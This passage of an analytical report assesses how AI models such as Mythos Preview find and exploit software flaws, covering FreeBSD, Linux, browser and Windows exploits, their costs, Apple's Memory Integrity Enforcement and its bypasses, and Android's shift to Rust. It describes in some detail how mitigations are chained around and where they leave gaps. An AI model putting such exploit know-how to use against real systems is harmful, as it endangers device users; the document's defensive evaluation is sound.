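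A stack canary would normally catch such an overflow, and KASLR would hide the addresses the exploit relies on, but neither protection applied here. FreeBSD's developers compiled the kernel with a setting that adds canaries only to functions with certain kinds of buffer, and the overflowed buffer was of a different kind. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a predictable address. The case therefore doesn't show that AI can defeat these mitigations.

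An older model could do much the same with human help. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, the security company Calif exploited the flaw with Claude Opus 4.6 three days after FreeBSD fixed it on 26 March. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to do this and almost never succeeded in writing exploits alone. The post also argues that Mythos Preview didn't really discover the flaw, because MIT had fixed the same error in its own version of the code in 2007 and the model could have seen that fix in training. That would make the discovery less impressive, but the model still had to write the exploit.

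flyingpenguin adds that a modern Linux kernel would have had both protections. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that, from reading the source code, they might have assumed canaries made the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed the gap. Defenders could use AI in the same way, to check whether a protection they have switched on really covers the code that needs it.

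### Linux attacks over a network and from a local account

Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside memory bounds, and many of these flaws could be triggered over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not produced a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences, which makes it the assessment's clearest example of mitigations working.

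The model tried to take over both the FreeBSD and Linux kernels remotely through memory errors. It succeeded on FreeBSD, where the main protections were missing, but failed on Linux, where they were present. This is consistent with the large effect of protections in ExploitGym, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the flaws were different and the FreeBSD one was unusually easy to exploit.

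The protections were much less effective against an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits that gave such a user full control, each by chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws. In one exploit, it used the first flaw to bypass KASLR, the second to read an important piece of memory and the third to change memory. KASLR did force the attacker to find another flaw, as assumed in the cost models, but Mythos Preview could find that flaw by itself.

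The difference is probably due to how much of the kernel each attacker can reach. A remote attacker can reach only the code that processes network traffic, while a local user can call on most of the rest and so has far more code in which to look for a second flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't say which defences stopped the remote attempts, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it fits the prediction that KASLR would stop an agent with one flaw to work with but not one that can search for others.

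Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It picked the 40 that looked most exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The same model did far worse in ExploitGym, where it exploited only three of 193 kernel flaws with protections on.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap:

- The model could choose its targets and add other flaws to a chain. ExploitGym counts only exploits that use the intended flaw.
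- It had more time. One of the two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail took most of a day or somewhat less, compared with ExploitGym's limit of two hours.
- Both of those exploits need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users. ExploitGym's protected kernels blocked ordinary users from some kernel features, so the same exploits might well have failed there.
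- In a few cases, the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw it was working on.

Carlini and colleagues reply to the last two points by saying they have similarly complex exploits for zero-days, several of which need no special permission. They couldn't publish these in April.

### Browser sandboxes

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, and that in one case it chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. If so, the model can do much of the work of building the kind of exploit chain that brokers offer millions of dollars for.

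It is less clear how much of this work the model did alone. The model found the initial flaws and gained control of memory without help, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One attack lets a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Another gives the attacker write access to the operating system's kernel as soon as someone visits a web page. Carlini and colleagues don't say how much time the researchers spent on this, how many attempts failed or what any of the browser exploits cost.

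Other testers had less success against sandboxes. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic says that outside testers found an early version very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date fixes. The released model might have done better, since Epoch AI found the April version much stronger than an early one, and the testers' results were still improving when they reached their compute limit. Their sandbox may also have been quite different from a browser's.

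Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the best outside view of how the model performs against a real browser. Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports that Mythos Preview and other models helped produce, and several describe ways to escape Firefox's sandbox. These escapes require the attacker to have already used another flaw to take over the sandboxed part of the browser. Mozilla usually doesn't write exploits for the bugs it fixes, so it confirmed that the flaws were real but didn't show that anyone could combine them into a complete attack.

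Mozilla's logs also show a protection that blocked one type of attack. In recent years, human researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the privileged part of Firefox. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default rather than fixing each case separately. The AI agents tried tampering with them many times and failed, though they found other ways out of the sandbox.

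### The Firefox 147 comparison

In the assessment's best-known result, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox 147, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. The test began with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each group and had to copy a secret file, which required running its own code. It succeeded in 72% of its 250 attempts and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

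The test ran on a stand-in for the part of Firefox that displays web pages, without the browser's sandbox or other defences, so it measures how well a model can complete the first stage of a browser attack. None of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over a computer running the real Firefox 147.

Anthropic found that nearly all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, even in attempts that started from a different crash. When it repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The ninetyfold gap in exploit counts mostly shows that Mythos Preview can use the best flaws consistently.

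A later test with a wider choice of flaws better measures the difference between the models. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six of Anthropic's models 18 recent security fixes for the same engine and asked them to identify and exploit the flaw each one fixed. Mythos Preview exploited eight, Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 is still large, but closer to eightfold than ninetyfold. Xiao and colleagues also tested the engine alone, so their results don't show whether the models could get past the sandbox either.

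### What the exploits cost

The table gives the published costs of using Mythos Preview. The Windows figures are from Xiao and colleagues and the rest are from Carlini and colleagues.

| Target | Work | Model cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD | 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, the worst of which crashes a machine |
| FFmpeg | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
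| Linux kernel | One exploit chain from known flaws | Under $2,000 | Full control from a local account |
| Windows kernel | 21 known flaws, three attempts each | $15,700 | Eight exploits that give full control from a local account |

Carlini and colleagues also mention that the run that found OpenBSD's worst flaw, a 27-year-old error in its networking code, cost under $50. They point out that this price is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find the flaw. Someone who wanted only that flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, which cost up to 400 times as much.

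If the 3,000 scans in the failed remote attacks on Linux cost about $20 each, like the ones on OpenBSD, they cost about $60,000 in total and produced no working exploit. A remote Linux exploit therefore probably cost at least tens of thousands of dollars in April, and possibly far more. Of the more than 20 Linux exploits that worked, Carlini and colleagues give the cost of two, which they chose as the best demonstrations.

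The Windows test is more useful because Xiao and colleagues chose the set of flaws beforehand and reported the failures. Microsoft had patched all 21 in January and February, too recently for the models to have learned about them in training. The models had no source code and had to compare the compiled software before and after each patch. Mythos Preview crashed the test machine with 18 of the flaws and turned eight into exploits that got past the kernel's protections, at an average of about $2,000 each.

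That is less than a sixth of RAND's $13,000 estimate for the labour of writing one exploit. But the Windows exploits work only from a local account, so a remote attacker would need at least one more exploit to get in.

The protections still kept Mythos Preview from getting full control with 10 of the 18 flaws it could trigger. Opus 4.8 could trigger 15 flaws but exploited none. In several attempts it defeated KASLR and found ways to read and change kernel memory, but it couldn't combine these steps into a complete attack. As with V8's inner sandbox, protections that completely stopped one model stopped a stronger one only about half the time.

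Some of Microsoft's estimates of how exploitable flaws are may also be out of date. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

### Selected cases and missing failures

Anthropic sells the model and chose which cases to publish. It had good reason to withhold details in April, when more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. But as a result, outsiders could check its weaker claims, such as the FreeBSD exploit, more easily than its stronger ones.

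The larger problem is missing information about failures. Carlini and colleagues do report some, including the model's failure to exploit Linux remotely and to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual-machine program written in a memory-safe language. But they don't say how many local Linux flaws or browser flaws it tried and failed to exploit. The protections would look weak if a dozen successes came from 15 attempts, but strong if they came from 1,500. So these demonstrations can't give the cost models the value they need for π_e, the share of flaws that an attacker can exploit.

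One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to measuring a success rate. The company ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. The model caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and a handful in the next two. In ten fully patched programs it reached the top grade, complete control over what the program does next, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third grade. Fewer than 2% of the model's graded crashes reached the top grade, though with only one run per entry point it had little chance to develop them.

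Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the main documents so that others can check the withheld findings later. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that it has not changed since April. Until then, the fingerprints prove very little, since the documents could be empty, as the researchers acknowledge.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably less able to attack industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software without an expert's help. This gives such systems some protection for now, but the protection doesn't come from mitigations, and an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing expertise.

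### Findings published since April

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the affected projects and knew that 629 had been fixed. About 95 of the 230 CVE records for these flaws were public.

These records support part of the April account. Two cover Linux kernel flaws that, according to the dashboard, let an ordinary user gain greater control of the machine, and others cover a similar attack on FreeBSD. Another describes a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual-machine program written mostly in Rust, that closely resembles the unnamed one from April. The records confirm individual flaws, but not whether the model's chains of two to four flaws worked as described.

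None of the public records describes a browser exploit chain. Carlini and colleagues had promised to release each withheld document once the flaw's disclosure process ended, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. For flaws reported in April, that deadline would have passed by mid-September. The claims could still be correct, because the dashboard covers only open-source projects and lists flaws one by one. But without a public record of the chain, the evidence for escaping both sandboxes is mainly Anthropic's own account.

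Some of the published flaws don't involve memory corruption, so the usual mitigations don't apply to them. One lets an attacker log in to the chat software Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password, and another lets an attacker bypass the certificate checks in Botan, a cryptography library.

Some support also comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, both found that it could chain minor flaws into serious exploits. Outside researchers have also used the model to help them gain full control of macOS on Apple's M5 chip, despite the chip's memory tagging. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench is still the strongest independent evidence on browsers, but it left out Chrome's outer sandbox.

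### Later models and other developers

Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as modestly better at security tasks. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes from a broad set of benchmarks that Mythos Preview shifted the trend in its models' abilities upward but did not make later progress faster.

Models from other companies have shown similar abilities. According to Epoch AI, the security company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting Irregular's tests, and that many of the attacks involved complex chains. In OpenAI's browser test in September, GPT-6 Astra adapted its exploit to an official release in 12 hours. This result also makes Anthropic's browser claims more believable, although both companies were reporting on their own models.

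More models can find flaws than can exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that some open models already find bugs about as well as Mythos Preview, and flyingpenguin cites a test in which all eight open-weight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

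Protections like those in Linux still matter a great deal against attackers with weaker models. But the failed remote attacks on Linux are less reassuring now than they were in April, because newer models are much better at getting past protections on other targets.

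## Adversarial tests of Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Most of the protections in these tests had been standard for years, so AI models could draw on a large public literature about getting around them. Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, is a better test of whether a new mitigation can withstand attackers who use AI. Apple spent five years building it, and the company's own security researchers tried to break it throughout that time. The security company Calif has since used AI to help bypass it, first on a Mac in May 2026 and then on iPhones in October.

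### How the design works

To exploit an overflow or a use-after-free, an attacker usually has to make the program treat one kind of data as another, such as a number from a message as a pointer. This requires getting an object of the right kind into the right place. Apple's allocators, the code that assigns memory to programs, make that difficult by keeping objects of different types in different areas. Apple added these allocators to the iPhone's kernel in iOS 15 and to other programs in iOS 17, so older phones have this part of MIE too.

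The allocators can separate only whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone. Many small objects share a page, and sorting them by type doesn't stop an overflow from one object into a neighbour in the same group. MIE relies on memory tagging to stop these overflows, with the processor checking the tag on every access. Arm's original version of tagging did not check access to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an attacker could use an overflow to change them. Apple worked with Arm on the stronger 2022 version, which makes this much harder.

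A separate monitor guards the memory that stores the secret tags, and Apple designed it to keep working even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. Leaks through the processor are harder to prevent. To save time, the processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on that work early, which is called speculative execution. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but that work can still affect the timing of later operations. An attacker who can measure those timing differences may be able to learn a tag without crashing the program.

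Apple describes three defences against this. It designed the chip so that tag values cannot influence speculative execution, and it often reseeds the random number generator so that attackers cannot predict new tags. It also limited Spectre variant 1, a speculative leak for which consumer operating systems had no practical fix. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more instances of that leak to have a good chance of success, or fewer if one of them is related to the flaw under attack.

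### What it costs to build

Apple rejected the faster mode of tagging because its delayed reports give attackers an opening. Keeping immediate checking on at all times takes a lot of hardware resources, including chip area, processor speed and memory to store the tags. Apple gives no figures, but says it devoted more of the A19 phone chip's resources to security than ever before. To limit the slowdown, it tags only the smaller allocations and relies on the memory allocators to protect the larger ones. Calif guesses that the whole project cost billions of dollars.

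In CyberScoop's *Apple’s new Memory Integrity Enforcement system deals a huge blow*, Patrick Wardle, who runs a company specialising in Apple security, says most other device makers would find it harder to do the same because they don't control both the chip and the operating system. At launch, MIE covered the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on Apple's devices, but makers of other apps had to opt in.

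According to Apple, two published research projects, StickyTags and TikTag, showed that speculative execution can reveal the memory tags on Google's Pixel phones, which let the researchers bypass tagging in both Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple's broader claim that Android makes poor use of tagging deserves some caution, since Apple was describing a competitor's product. But the Pixel results show that the protection tagging provides depends heavily on how it is implemented.

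### Apple's own attackers

Apple's attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. In one test, the team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real attackers had used against iPhones. Normally, an attacker who loses one memory-corruption flaw can substitute another, because most such flaws let an attacker do similar things. With MIE on, the team could not repair any of the chains this way. Apple shows six of the chains as examples and marks the steps at which the allocators, the tags or both would have stopped the attack.

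Old exploit chains are a fairly easy test, since their makers had no reason to plan for MIE. So Apple also picked the recent flaws it thought had the best chance of surviving and worked through every way of exploiting each one. The few effects that remained were too unreliable to build an attack on. MIE also acts early in an attack, when the attacker can do very little.

Apple acknowledges that some flaws survive MIE, such as overflows that stay inside a single allocation, but calls them "extremely rare". It doesn't say how many recent flaws it examined, so outsiders can't work out what share attackers could still exploit. Rarity also offers less protection when AI finds flaws by the thousand, which models could not yet do when the evaluation ended. If, hypothetically, one flaw in a thousand survived MIE, a search that found 5,000 would yield about five that did.

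### Coruna and DarkSword

Two leaked attack kits show why stopping old exploit chains is useful. Coruna contains 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. According to MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026), Google's researchers first saw it in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it. It later reached a Russian espionage group and then Chinese criminals. The other kit, DarkSword, uses six flaws to take control of the kernel after a single click. 8kSec, a mobile security company, cites a Google report of March 2026 that several groups had adopted DarkSword.

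A chain that cost millions of dollars to develop can therefore end up with people who paid far less and could not have built it. AI may make such secondhand chains more useful. Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)* describes how Claude helped a researcher take apart Coruna's browser exploit and adapt it to a Mac, and then wrote its own variant. By then Coruna had leaked in full and Apple had fixed the flaws it uses.

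MIE seems to work well against second-hand exploit kits. According to Apple's research, as cited by Calif, it disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including Coruna and DarkSword. An attacker who got a kit from someone else would have to find new flaws and redesign much of the chain, which is harder than adapting a working exploit. But MIE protects only recent devices. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told CyberScoop that the journalists and grassroots groups it supports often use phones several generations old and struggle to afford new ones.

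### The Mac exploit

Apple also put MIE in the M5, the chip in its newest laptops. Calif found a way to attack the Mac by accident while studying how AI could help write exploits that work despite memory tagging. According to Calif, Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April 2026, Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and they had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit combined two flaws and several techniques to give an ordinary user of the Mac full control of it, with MIE switched on in the kernel.

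Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. Calif credits Dang with the discovery but also writes that the model found the flaws quickly because they belong to known types. Presumably the model did much of the searching under Dang's direction. The people seem to have contributed most to bypassing MIE. Calif says that this step needed human expertise, and considers it "tricky" for a model to bypass a new mitigation alone. Calif hasn't published a log of the work, so outsiders can't tell how much longer the people would have taken without the model, or whether the model would have succeeded without them.

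Judging by the dates, the exploit took roughly 19 days of labour in total, assuming Dang and Maine worked all seven days and Blazakis worked five. Before AI, RAND's specialists needed an average of about 16 days to write an exploit after finding the flaw. So a team with AI spent roughly as long on the newest protection available as earlier experts spent on an ordinary exploit. At RAND's rate of $805 a day, the labour cost about $15,000, although people with these skills probably earn more and the figure excludes the cost of the model.

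Nobody tested how long the same team would have needed with MIE off, which would be more useful to know. The nearest comparison is with Xiao and colleagues' Windows tests, in which Mythos Preview turned known flaws into local exploits for about $2,000 each in model costs. That suggests MIE made a local exploit several times more expensive, mainly because human experts were needed again. The comparison is loose, since Windows is a different system and the model already had Microsoft's fixes to work from.

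### Did five years of work fall in five days?

Some coverage of the result was sensational. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) described the Wall Street Journal's story as "heavy on hyperbole" and Calif's own post as much more informative.

The five days leave out the search for suitable flaws. In *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) count about five days from the discovery of the flaws to a polished exploit, whereas ironPeak, a security blog, describes the team as going from "no bugs in hand" to a working exploit in that time. The company had been reporting flaws to Apple since March, 38 of them by late July, and the exploit used only two. The researchers describe this pair as especially powerful, though not uniquely so. The title of their later conference talk mentioned building on "the ashes of 100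 vulnerabilities", which also suggests that most flaws were of little use against MIE.

Calif's bypass depended on two particular flaws, and Apple blocked it by fixing them, so MIE itself was not defeated. ironPeak, as quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), still considered MIE "a real improvement". The attack was also local, meaning the attacker already needed an account on the Mac or a program running there, so it provided little evidence about remote attacks on iPhones.

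The speed is still bad news for defenders. Calif reported to Apple in the week of 11 May, and the fixes were available in macOS 26.6 by 27 July, up to 11 weeks later. (Apple's update of 11 May also credited Calif and Claude, but for a different kernel flaw.) A fix that takes two months does little to hinder a team that can replace a lost exploit in a week, provided the team can keep finding flaws of the right kind. In that case, the supply of flaws limits the attacker much more than labour does. This corresponds to the row of the worked example in which a single mitigation can just about offset AI, but only while suitable flaws stay expensive.

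### The July challenge

Blazakis and colleagues published the two flaws after the fixes were out. They challenged people, AI systems and mixed teams to build an exploit before Calif presented its version at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The researchers called the Mac kernel one of the hardest benchmarks for AI-assisted exploit writing, partly because there is little public discussion of how to attack it. They admitted the challenge was artificial, since these flaws might not be the easiest way to take over a Mac.

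One entrant was Twinkle, an AI agent run by the security researcher Matt Suiche. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Twinkle, 2026) describes five days spent trying to rebuild the exploit with Kimi K3, the open-weight model that had completed none of ExploitBench's tasks in July. Running the same agent on the same two flaws with MIE on and off could eventually provide the missing measurement.

The published flaws are also relevant to the prediction that successful attacks on tagged systems would seldom rely on guessing. One of the two lets an attacker read kernel memory that should be off limits, so the exploit could have read secrets instead of guessing them. Calif promised a 55-page report with the full technical details but had not added it to its list of Apple research by the end of September, so the prediction remains plausible but unconfirmed.

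According to the same list, Calif wrote two exploits in four hours in August that gave full control of a Mac remotely, without logging in, so attacks on Macs don't always have to start from a local account. The exploits may not have involved memory corruption, in which case MIE would not have applied.

### iPhones

For most of the year, there was little public sign that anyone could break into an up-to-date iPhone. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* describes a "jailbreak drought". A jailbreak is an exploit that removes the maker's restrictions from a phone. ElcomSoft sells tools for extracting data from phones, so it had no reason to exaggerate the drought. The first public jailbreak for iOS 26 came 326 days after its release and, according to TechSpot, supports iOS 26 only on phones with A12 and A13 chips, which are too old to have MIE. Since even phones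 without MIE went nearly a year without a public jailbreak, other protections or a lack of people trying must explain much of the drought.

Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of a current iPhone on 16 October at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents videos of the attacks, which arrive through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. According to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, the victim only has to open a PDF, and the attacker's control survives a restart. No public jailbreak of a current iPhone had survived a restart since iOS 9. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the demonstration used an iPhone 18 Pro, and that an exploit chain of this kind has to escape the sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat hardware protections such as pointer authentication. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak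 parade with iOS update* reports that the attack also bypassed MIE. The attack worked almost unchanged on the iPhone Duo, Apple's new folding phone.

The caveat that Calif had attacked only a Mac, and only from a local account, therefore stopped applying after about five months. Later in October, Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed most of the flaws, according to MacTechNews. As with the Mac, Apple could fix the flaws quickly once it knew about them, but a spyware company would not have reported them.

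On 3 November, Calif took over an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off risky features for people who expect to be targets. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes how the victim accepted a PDF sent from a nearby device, after which the attacker's control survived an update to iOS 27.2. It was unclear whether the attack would work on a phone that already had the update. In March, MacRumors had reported that Lockdown Mode stops Coruna, and Apple had said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in that mode. A demonstration by researchers doesn't contradict Apple's statement, but Stefan Esser, a member of Calif's team, called such statements mostly marketing. Esser thinks the setting can turn an attack that needs no action from the victim into one that needs a click, but cannot rule attacks out.

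Esser also revealed a gap in MIE's coverage. In Lockdown Mode, the iPhone opens such PDFs in its Preview app, which MIE protects only while that mode is on. Calif had to get past MIE there, but someone attacking the same app with Lockdown Mode off would not. Apple could close this gap without a new kind of mitigation by protecting the app all the time, with some loss of speed.

It is harder to tell how much of the iPhone work AI did. WinFuture reports that models, including some from Anthropic, helped the team find flaws and work out how Apple's compiled software behaves, but that Calif did not say which models it used. According to Rechsteiner, the team said in a talk that it had access to an unreleased security model from OpenAI's Astra series, which it said could help create, within a few hours, attacks that need at most one click. If that is accurate, the human expertise needed against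 MIE in May had become much less of an obstacle by the autumn. Calif has not published its failures, its costs or the number of flaws it went through, so the claim is hard to compare with the benchmark results.

The first public bypass of MIE on a Mac came less than eight months after Apple introduced it, and the first on an iPhone came after 13 months. Earlier mitigations seemed to keep their full value for about three years, but that figure measures the time until experts had routine ways around them, which is usually well after the first bypass. All of these attacks on MIE came from one company with unusually skilled staff and early access to restricted models. MIE will have lost most of its value when people without those advantages can bypass it, or when spyware makers' prices for iPhone exploit chains start to fall.

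## Measured results of moving to memory-safe languages

Apple's five years of work on MIE made memory errors much harder to exploit, but attackers with the right flaws still succeeded. Memory-safe languages instead prevent most memory errors from occurring. *SoK* graded the evidence for 15 proposed responses to AI vulnerability research and rated it "strong" only for memory-safe languages. It found no source that tested any of the 15 against attackers who use AI. The evidence therefore shows how many flaws these languages prevent, but their effect on attackers has to be inferred.

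### Android's results

Android is the best-measured case. Around 2019, its developers began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code, including Java, Kotlin and later Rust, which can replace C and C++ in low-level code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google (2024) had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

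Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 mainly because there were fewer of them, not because people found more flaws of other kinds. Memory errors fell about sixfold, from 223 to 36, while the percentages imply that other vulnerabilities rose by more than half, from about 70 to about 114. That rise also makes it unlikely that researchers had just stopped looking.

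Google had no control group, and it was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years. It thinks that work may be why memory errors fell even faster than its simulations predicted. Still, the share of memory errors closely followed the share of new code in memory-unsafe languages.

A sixfold drop could greatly raise costs for an attacker who needs several flaws. In the worked example, AI cut the price of a flaw from $50,000 to $5,000 and the cost of a three-flaw attack from $160,000 to $27,000. If flaws became six times as rare, and so six times as expensive to find, each would cost $30,000 and the attack would cost $102,000. That would restore the cost to nearly two-thirds of its original level without any new mitigation. The calculation assumes that the attacker needs memory errors and that the number of reported flaws reflects the number still hidden.

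### The thousandfold estimate

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The calculation is simple. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability:

Rust: 1 flaw / 5 million lines = 0.2 flaws per million lines

C and C++: about 1,000 flaws per million lines

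The ratio of these densities is 5,000, so "more than 1,000" leaves some margin, which is sensible because a count of one is very uncertain. The upper end of a 95% interval for that count is about 5.6 flaws, which would lower the ratio to about 900.

The two bodies of code may not be comparable. Researchers have had many years to find flaws in Android's C and C++, while most of its Rust is recent. If the Rust were two years old on average and flaws took an average of 2.5 years to find, researchers would have found only about 55% of them so far. Correcting for this would roughly halve the ratio. The historical C and C++ figure also includes code written before developers had today's testing tools, so new C++ might have fewer flaws. The estimate was also made in 2025, before the large AI searches of 2026. But even if all this made the ratio ten times too high, Rust would still have a hundred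 times fewer flaws.

Vander Stoep also reports that moving to Rust saved developers time. Google's engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. These figures reflect large-scale use, since by 2025 Google was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to its own Android code.

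Google compared only its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. It didn't assign languages at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for projects that were easier to get right. The figures are good evidence that Rust needn't slow an experienced team down, but weaker evidence that switching to Rust makes a team faster. Either would be a big advantage over the broad defences of 2014, many of which at least doubled a program's running time.

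### A near miss

The one vulnerability counted in the estimate, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that handles pictures. It resembled the picture decoder error in the messaging-app example, except that it was in unsafe Rust. Google fixed it before it reached a public release.

Attackers couldn't have exploited the flaw on most phones, because Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, puts guard pages around larger allocations. The program isn't allowed to access these pages, so an overflow that runs into one causes a crash before it can corrupt anything else. This protection doesn't depend on chance or on a secret. The crash also helped developers notice the flaw, but the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow had happened, which slowed the diagnosis until Google improved the reports. Scudo is not yet mandatory, and Google is working with other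 phone makers to change that.

Mitigations and memory-safe languages can strengthen each other. In ExploitGym, standard protections stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits. Protections that effective would leave an attacker with about 60 of a system's 200 exploitable flaws, but would probably leave none if a memory-safe language had already reduced the 200 to one.

### Vulnerability decay

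When Google introduced Rust into Android, more than 70% of the platform's code was memory-unsafe, and the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety* says rewriting all of it isn't feasible. Google argues that a full rewrite is also unnecessary. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch new development to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

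The best measurement of this decay comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, and the lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, like radioactive decay. The half-life is therefore:

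1,501 × ln 2 ≈ 1,041 days, or about 2.9 years

The share of flaws left after t days is:

2^(−t / 1,041)

If the old part of a codebase contains 1,000 memory errors and developers write all new code in a memory-safe language, 500 errors remain after 2.9 years, about 296 after five years, and about 88 after ten. The rate of decline varies a lot between projects, as the table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the average lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

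| Project | Average lifetime | Half-life | Left after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 9% |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 2.5 years | 26% |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 35% |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 4.9 years | 50% |
| All flaws in the study | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 30% |

Google uses the same reasoning to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure uses the study's average vulnerability lifetime, and the higher one uses the 2.5-year lifetime that Google observed in Android and Chromium.

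There is other evidence that software improves with age. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable over 22 years and Firefox over nine, although newer code wasn't necessarily more secure than older code had been when new. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that an earlier decline in OpenBSD didn't show that its flaws were approaching zero, since new code kept adding more.

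All such measurements include only flaws that somebody found, so a codebase could have a short half-life and still contain many flaws that were too difficult for the tools of the time to find. There was already a hint of this in 2022. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year, and Alexopoulos and colleagues thought projects were more likely to be adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than to be catching up. The introduction of automated testing with random inputs did not clearly shorten the lifetimes of memory errors either.

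### Old code under AI search

Google's argument for leaving old code alone depends partly on the remaining flaws being hard to find. AI models have since found flaws that had gone undetected for decades, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Pesoli and colleagues warn against reading too much into such cases, because a flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is or how hard it was to find. A better test is whether people are finding flaws in old code at a higher rate than before.

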